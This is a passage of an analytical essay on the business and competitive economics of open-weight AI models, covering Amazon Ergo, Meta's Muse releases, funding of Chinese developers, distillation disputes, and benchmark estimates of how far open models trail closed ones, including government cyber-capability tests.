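| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 3.6 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 68.8 |

Amazon published these figures, some from its own runs and some from public leaderboards. Ergo beats Kimi on the private tasks, which Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. But outsiders can't check those tasks, and Kimi leads on three of the four public coding tests. A customer who cared only about quality could download Kimi for free. Amazon therefore couldn't have charged much for Ergo's weights, so it gave up little by publishing them.

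Amazon competes on speed and price instead. On the private tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's. Ergo is cheap to run partly because it uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026).

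*Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reported that Amazon launched Ergo alongside a new chip and computing system. Amazon can still earn a margin on the hardware, which people who download Ergo's weights don't get. On Bedrock, Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second. A "Turbo" version, which pairs two kinds of Trainium chip, reaches 2,200, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and model work, promised to tune partners' models for the same hardware, which fits a company that cares more about selling computing than about whose model customers choose.

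Other hosts quickly took a share of the benefit. By 3 December, two days after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies offering Ergo. The cheapest, which had paid nothing towards the training, charged $0.90 and $2.70, 10% less than Amazon.

Amazon benefits in the same way from models that other companies publish. Ticong reports that Amazon added 18 models to Bedrock in December 2025, bringing the total close to 100, and Amazon can rent out computing for each one without having trained it. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that customers worried about their bills were shifting to cheaper open models.

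A shift from closed models to cheaper open ones may not raise Amazon's income. If a customer replaces a closed model on Bedrock with one that costs a tenth as much, total spending falls unless the customer runs ten times as many tasks. Amazon gains only if it was keeping a small share of the closed model's price, or if usage grows a lot. Amazon also has a stake in closed models, having committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024.

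### Meta's changes of course

Meta fits the example least well, because it has mostly bought computing rather than sold it. According to its annual report for 2024, Meta earned about $160.6 billion of its $164.5 billion revenue from advertising and spent $39.2 billion on data centres and other capital investment. It released the first Llama model in 2023 and kept publishing the weights of new versions for two years.

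Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for releasing models openly in a public letter in July 2024. He expected AI to follow the path of Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals, and called openness "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). His main commercial argument was that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. Publishing Llama therefore cost it no revenue, while a company like OpenAI would have been giving away its product.

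CJR, a journalism magazine, reported that analysts at the time saw Meta's lack of a cloud business as another reason for it to publish Llama's weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could offer their models cheaply by running them in their own clouds. By publishing the weights, Meta got Google and Amazon to host Llama. Meta also ran Llama in its own apps, so it saved money whenever an outsider found a cheaper way to run the model.

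In 2025 Meta changed direction and hired a new research team to build models that it could keep private and charge for. Llama had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On 8 April 2026 Meta presented the team's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* but did not release the weights.

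Zuckerberg had more or less predicted this in his 2024 letter, when he argued that openness cost Meta little because it didn't sell models. Once Meta planned to sell them, giving them away would cost it revenue, and it stopped publishing its best weights. Safety may also have played a part, since Zuckerberg cited new risks in 2025, but the policy changed just as Meta's commercial interest did.

Meta partly reversed course again in August 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger Muse model, a method called distillation. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as suited to private use on a person's own machine. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026)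 reports that on the same day Meta promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with extra safety training. The model has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) shows it running on two linked Apple desktop computers. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a newer, more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

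The licence for Muse Spark Open is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Riley reports that developers can adapt the model and build it into their software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million a year. Meta can therefore still earn money when other companies sell the model. On the day after release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. By contrast, Ergo's hosts were already undercutting Amazon after two days. A fee or minimum price in Meta's agreements would explain the identical prices, but the hosts may also have copied one another at launch.

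Several explanations fit Meta's return to open weights. Patience sees it as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware that Meta doesn't control, which suits Glimmer because it runs on laptops. The return also had a political purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Glimmer and criticised American restrictions that benefit "foreign labs". In the essay, quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he called restricting open-source AI a mistake and presented open models as a way to stop a few institutions from controlling the technology.

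Meta's plans for making money had changed as well. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing. In September, he told Meta's developer conference that the company's Muse assistant would be free for "a huge number of tokens" and that Meta expected to profit from a small fee on transactions, according to *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026). If that works, the model becomes a complement again, this time to shopping and other business that the assistant carries out. But the fees were still only a plan, and Meta was also selling access to its models.

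### Hiring, standards, outside help and weaker rivals

Companies and commentators often cite hiring as another reason to publish models, since researchers like to work on things that other people can see and use. Meta's record offers little support for this, because in 2025, when it most needed researchers, it relied on money. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* describes a $14.3 billion deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for some engineers. Meta staffed the new team while it was moving away from open models. Openness may still help a company recruit if it can't pay so much.

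Setting a standard is a better reason, at least for tools. Meta researchers created PyTorch, and the company handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2022. So many people write their models in PyTorch that Google had to build TorchTPU to attract them to its chips. Meta keeps adding to this advantage. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the release's fast inference code, written in Helion, and its support for fine-tuning in TorchTitan, both of which are PyTorch projects.

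A model is a much weaker standard. Spolsky thought hardware companies would find it very hard to make software interchangeable, because people get attached to the programs they know. Rickard argues in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* that cloud companies are now making software interchangeable. Open-weight models make this easy because vLLM runs models from many developers, and a customer can often switch by changing a setting and repeating some tests. In October, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. Less than seven weeks later, Ergo beat it on all seven coding tests that Amazon reported.

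Publishing can also bring free improvements from outside. Spolsky called this a myth in Netscape's case, and Google invited volunteers to add GPU support to JetStream but never got it. Meta did better with Llama. In 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a programmer outside the company, wrote llama.cpp to run Llama on ordinary laptops, and three years later Meta listed it among the programs that run Muse Spark Open. But outsiders mostly improve the software around a model. They can't fix the weights together line by line, as they would a program, and even if they fine-tune their own copies, the developer still has to train the next version itself.

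The last motive is to weaken competitors. A free model limits what anyone can charge for a closed model of similar quality, and a company with other income can withstand this better than one that depends on model sales. Meta's licences are consistent with this aim. From Llama 2 onwards, any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed Meta's permission to use the model. This excluded almost no one except a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

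But Meta and Google have held back their strongest models, which limits the damage their free ones can do. Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much as Ergo and solves 85% of Amazon's private tasks, compared with 65% for Ergo, and many customers will pay the difference for difficult work. Free models put more pressure on the price of simpler work, including work that Meta wants to sell. In a July 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg described Meta's aim as strong models "at very low cost". With that plan, Meta has to compete with its own free weights and with those of smaller developers such as Moonshot and Mistral.

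## How other developers fund open models, and the effect on competition

Moonshot and Mistral have no advertising business like Meta's and no chips to sell like Nvidia's, so they need another way to pay for training. Open weights make this difficult. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training, expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date, and pays $0.50 to generate each million tokens. Training adds $1 per million tokens, so the developer has to charge $1.50 to break even. A hosting company that downloads the weights doesn't have to pay for training and can make a profit at $0.60.

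Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for evidence that competition between hosts lowers prices on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available through Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic, but always at the same price. In summer 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models $1.86. Competition between hosts probably explains only part of the gap, since many closed models were also larger or better. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

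### Where the money comes from

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and has to publish its accounts. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $142 million and its research spending at $317 million. A year earlier, Z.ai made most of its money by installing models on customers' machines. Now 86.5% of its revenue comes from its hosted service, the part of its business that other hosts can undercut.

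But Z.ai has been raising its prices. According to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026), the average price of its hosted service roughly doubled between the start of the year and August, while the cost of generating a token fell by about 80%. The service's gross margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from −0.4% to 24.6%. Z.ai, listed as Knowledge Atlas, also sells a coding subscription, and reported more than 242,000 paying developers and a 30% price rise in February. Many customers evidently would rather pay the developer than look for a cheaper host.

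Z.ai's hosted service earned a 24.6% margin on $123 million of revenue, or about $30 million, which is less than a tenth of what the company spent on research. Sales have since grown quickly. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that the hosted service's August revenue, multiplied by 12, was $1.6 billion. Six months at that rate and the same margin would yield $197 million, which would still cover less than two-thirds of the first half's research spending.

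Investors cover the rest. In July Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to fund six years of research at its first-half rate of spending. The buyers paid HK$1,588 a share, and by the end of August the shares were worth a quarter less.

Moonshot depends on investors too. It raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion, roughly 100 times its reported annual revenue, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, which rent out computing and so benefit when models are free. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it launched on 16 July. That is a high price for a Chinese model, as DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87, but it is well below the $50 that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.

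Moonshot protected that price by selling K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights and by restricting the licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter at release, most at Moonshot's own price. The cost of hardware also keeps out small hosts. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an estimate of $4 million to $6 million for each rack of chips that can run the model well.

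Publishing the weights also suits a company that is short of chips. Moonshot paused new subscriptions soon after the launch because it couldn't keep up with demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computing infrastructure. If large hosts pay for their agreements, Moonshot can earn money from customers it lacks the capacity to serve.

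Mistral also sold access to Large 4 before releasing the weights and restricted paid hosting. Its outside funding includes €1.7 billion from a 2025 round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models, and Gordon reports that DeepSeek is considering a listing in Shanghai. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. It now sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Free weights help that business because customers need a model to start from.

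State support is the hardest source of money to measure. City-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, but subsidies can also come as cheap electricity, land or loans. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) thinks that Chinese industrial policy is probably behind these developers' rise, but that outsiders may never know how far they could support themselves. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.

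This doesn't explain why a company with such large losses gives its weights away. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain and lose from openness. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must expect the rest to come later. That conclusion assumes that developers understand the costs and benefits of releasing their models openly.

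Chinese developers say a longer-term aim is to win users abroad. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". The words "right now" leave room for Z.ai to close its models once it has enough customers, as Meta did for a while.

### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

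Distillation can cut the cost of building a model. The developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, known as the teacher, and records its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time, using the same error of −log p as in ordinary training. If the teacher also reveals the probability q that it gave to each possible token, the student can learn from all of them at once, with the error

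−(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is the student's probability for the same token. If the teacher rated "doctor" at 60% and "physician" at 35%, the student learns that both words fit, while a recorded answer would contain only one of them. Closed services usually reveal few of these probabilities or none, so outsiders mostly have to work from the text.

Distillation saves a developer from having to pay experts to write good answers or find such answers by trial and error. The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

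In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check these claims against Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

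If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, all 16 million would have cost about $800,000 and yielded 32 billion tokens. Distillation would then have provided high-quality examples very cheaply, but 32 billion tokens is little text compared with the trillions used in the first phase of training a large model. The Chinese developers would still have had to pay for that phase. DeepSeek's alleged share is less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges.

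The accusations returned after the launch of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Other officials raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the Americans had no actual evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Gordon reports one such case, in which Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

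Two prominent American commentators doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. One is Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, whose view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed its Chinese competitors could only copy. The other is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he concludes that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution. He points to Moonshot's own technical work, including changes to the model's design and training that the company estimates made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

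Lambert also thinks distillation is getting harder. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he explains that a student model could once learn from another model's complete answers. The best coding agents now learn more from simulated environments, which a closed developer can easily hide.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes K3's uneven results as a possible sign of distillation. A British government test found K3 far behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, and it is also weaker in mathematics. A model trained on another model's outputs might well copy its strengths in some areas and miss others. But a company with few chips might also have concentrated on coding, so the uneven results don't establish whether K3 was distilled. Even if Moonshot distilled Claude, as Anthropic says, it could have achieved most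 of K3's quality by other means.

### What a free equivalent costs a closed developer

A hypothetical closed model that costs $600 million to build and earns $100 million a month after running costs breaks even in six months. If an equally good free model appears before then, the developer's profit or loss depends on how much of that monthly margin it keeps. The figures below assume that the developer replaces its model after a year.

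| Free equivalent appears after | Profit over the year if the margin falls to zero | Profit over the year if the margin falls to $40 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$300 million | $60 million |
| 6 months | $0 | $240 million |
| 9 months | $300 million | $420 million |
| Never | $600 million | $600 million |

Ball argued in July 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Lambert agrees, arguing that closed developers would have less profit to put into their next models, and that investors would value them less and give them less money. The example gives this argument some support, because profit falls in every case where a free equivalent appears. In the example, a developer that expected only three months' lead and no margin afterwards shouldn't spend more than $300 million on the model.

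But the margin is unlikely to fall to zero. Customers have already built their products around the closed model, and many will stay for its reliability, its extra features or the developer's support. With a three-month lead, the developer in the example breaks even if it keeps a third of its margin.

Competition can also give a developer more reason to invest. Suppose its next model would earn $120 million a month. If the old model would have kept earning $100 million, the new one adds only $20 million. If free models have eliminated the old model's profit, the new one adds $120 million. A closed developer that stops investing will soon have nothing to sell that customers can't get for free.

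So far, investment has held up. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, compared the market's reaction to K3 with the panic of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day. Yet spending on AI infrastructure for all of 2025 was an estimated $520 billion, according to Nagle and Yue. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. Investment might have been even higher without open models, but there is no way to observe this.

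Lambert disagrees with Ball mainly about whether slower investment would be bad. He expects open models to speed up the use of AI across the economy while slowing the race at the frontier, and he thinks the extra time would help people deal with new capabilities. Ball's argument therefore counts against open weights only for people who want the frontier to advance as fast as possible, or who fear that a country with slower developers will lose its lead.

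### Who uses open models, and what they save

Nagle and Yue's study provides the most detailed public evidence on how much customers use open models. They collected daily price and usage data from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched it with benchmark scores. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but they accounted for only 21% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the leading open developer, took in $76,000.

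Nagle and Yue found that, after adjusting for price and test scores, open models got between 63% and 88% less use than closed ones, although the result was not statistically significant in some versions of the calculation. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

To estimate the lost savings, Nagle and Yue identified, for each week, the closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher score. They then calculated what customers would have spent if all use of those closed models had moved to the alternatives. In the middle estimate, OpenRouter's customers would have spent 70.6% less. Applying that percentage to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion gives lost savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. Under other assumptions, the figure ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3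 billion.

Customers may have had good reasons to spend this money, such as reliability, trust or the cost of switching, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate these from wasteful habits. They assume that a company using Claude Sonnet 4 to edit a large body of code would lose nothing by moving to any open model with a higher score on, say, science questions. They also had to extrapolate from a service with less than 1% of the market. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models. Their estimate of what users of open models already save is much smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

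*State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This compares different models, and expensive ones tend to be better, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer cut its own price. The finding is consistent with customers paying for closed models when the work is valuable and sending simpler work in bulk to open ones. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Gordon.

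Use of open models has grown since then. The venture investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69%. If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, that share would bring in only about a quarter of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. Across AI as a whole, open models do about a third of the work and receive 4% of the money, according to a Mozilla report cited in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* by Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer.

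OpenRouter's figures don't include people who run models on their own machines, like the members of r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues studied. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely read more than 120 of the busiest discussions. Many members cared more about control than price. One needed to keep therapy patients' data private, and another had seen a company's unannounced update break their work.

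The forum's members disagreed about how much running models at home saves. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Both could be right, because the first left out the cost of the hardware. Lee and colleagues present these as anecdotes from individual enthusiasts, so the figures are weak evidence of what a typical business would save.

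### Whether open models spread power

In *Nature* in 2024, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed supporters' frequent claim that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. They argued that control of AI rests on computing, data and the means of reaching customers, and that all three stay concentrated even when a developer publishes everything it can. As Lee and colleagues summarise one part of the argument, people who want to do their own research and development still need data centres and specialised hardware.

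Their case is strongest on computing. Sixteen hosts could compete to run DeepSeek-V3, but nearly all hosts depend on chips from a handful of suppliers. Some r/LocalLLaMA members pooled their computers to train larger versions of WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model, but they started from weights that Meta had paid to train. Their largest version had about 30 billion weights, and K3 has more than 90 times as many.

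Moonshot's record suggests that the barrier is lower than Widder, Whittaker and West implied, at least for a well-funded start-up. Its models came close to the best closed ones with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic had. Its weights have also helped other companies enter the market. Cursor, which sells a coding tool in competition with Anthropic and OpenAI, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent. Cursor therefore did not have to train a large model from scratch or depend entirely on a competitor for one, though it still depended on Moonshot's decision to publish. Moonshot in turn depends on Alibaba and Tencent for some of its money.

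Access to customers may matter more as models become easier to swap. Krikorian argues that power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that controls what it can read, remember and do. A company that lets an AI assistant manage its email for a year accumulates a long record of instructions and preferences. If the assistant's maker keeps that record in a format other software can't read, the company will find it hard to switch, even if it could download an equally good model for free. Mozilla makes open software and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument would also explain why open models can do a third of the work and earn so little of the money.

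## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The faster free open-weight models catch up with closed ones, the more pressure they put on them. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. To measure the lag, they take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the dates.

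*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag would be 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access.

A lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. An average over the whole year will therefore be higher than the lags measured on release days.

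### The British cyber tests

The most detailed public study covers hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually need a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

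AISI also ran longer tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about as far along as the older Opus 4.5.

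| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 204 days, or 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (24 April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 151 days, or 5 months |

AISI rounds this to a lag of four to seven months. That range understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader in hacking. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Those measurements came from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much the lag has really shrunk.

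AISI trusts the range results less than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges. A model may stall on a range because it can't carry out a particular attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though extra attempts don't help at a step the model never gets past. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5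 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July study couldn't show whether open-weight models would follow as quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro later did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest range. The lag is four to five months, counted to the release of Kimi's weights.

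### Other estimates

Other groups' estimates for hacking fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks.

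*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly at hacking to Opus 4.6, a model four months older. This agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

To get an overall figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

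p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. This lets it compare models that took different tests. But the formula gives each model only one ability, and GLM-5.2's scores don't fit that assumption very well:

| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
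|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing bugs in well-known code | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench: exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model available with the closed models that had led before it. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is clearly better. To test this, it randomly redraws the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores, and the open-weight model counts as level if it wins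 in at least 5% of the redraws.

Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins at least 5% of redraws of their scores, a rule that is generous to open models. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. If catching up requires a higher score, Kimi was at least five months behind. If Kimi won 5% of the redraws against Gemini, the two count as level and the lag is shorter. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, its average estimate of the lag rose from four months to six.

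### Why the figures differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tasks. Judged only by GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up with Opus 4.8, because both models answer nearly every question correctly, but harder tests can reveal a gap. Open-weight models also catch up more slowly on some skills than others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

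Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and has not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench, but by 6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Tuning probably explains part of this difference, but GLM-5.2 also trailed by 31 points on CTF-Archive Diamond, which is public. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of four months may be too low.

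Scores also depend on the prompts and software around the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The number of tokens that testers allow can matter far more. Lyptus estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with a limit of 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of 10 million. It also found that the length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger token limit was worth ten months of progress, which is longer than any of the recent lags. Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker with a fixed budget could buy many more from a cheap open-weight model, so the lag at equal cost may be shorter.

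*How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run. If testers try more closed models than open ones, some closed model will probably pass early by chance, which would make open models look further behind than they are.

Nearly all these estimates use models that the public can try. If a closed developer finishes a model and holds it back for three months, the measured lag is three months shorter than the true one. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons.

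### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

The best evidence that the public gap has narrowed is that AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. SemiAnalysis also sees open models catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead and others work out how it did so, partly through distillation. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. But closed developers keep improving, so this doesn't mean that the current gap has halved.

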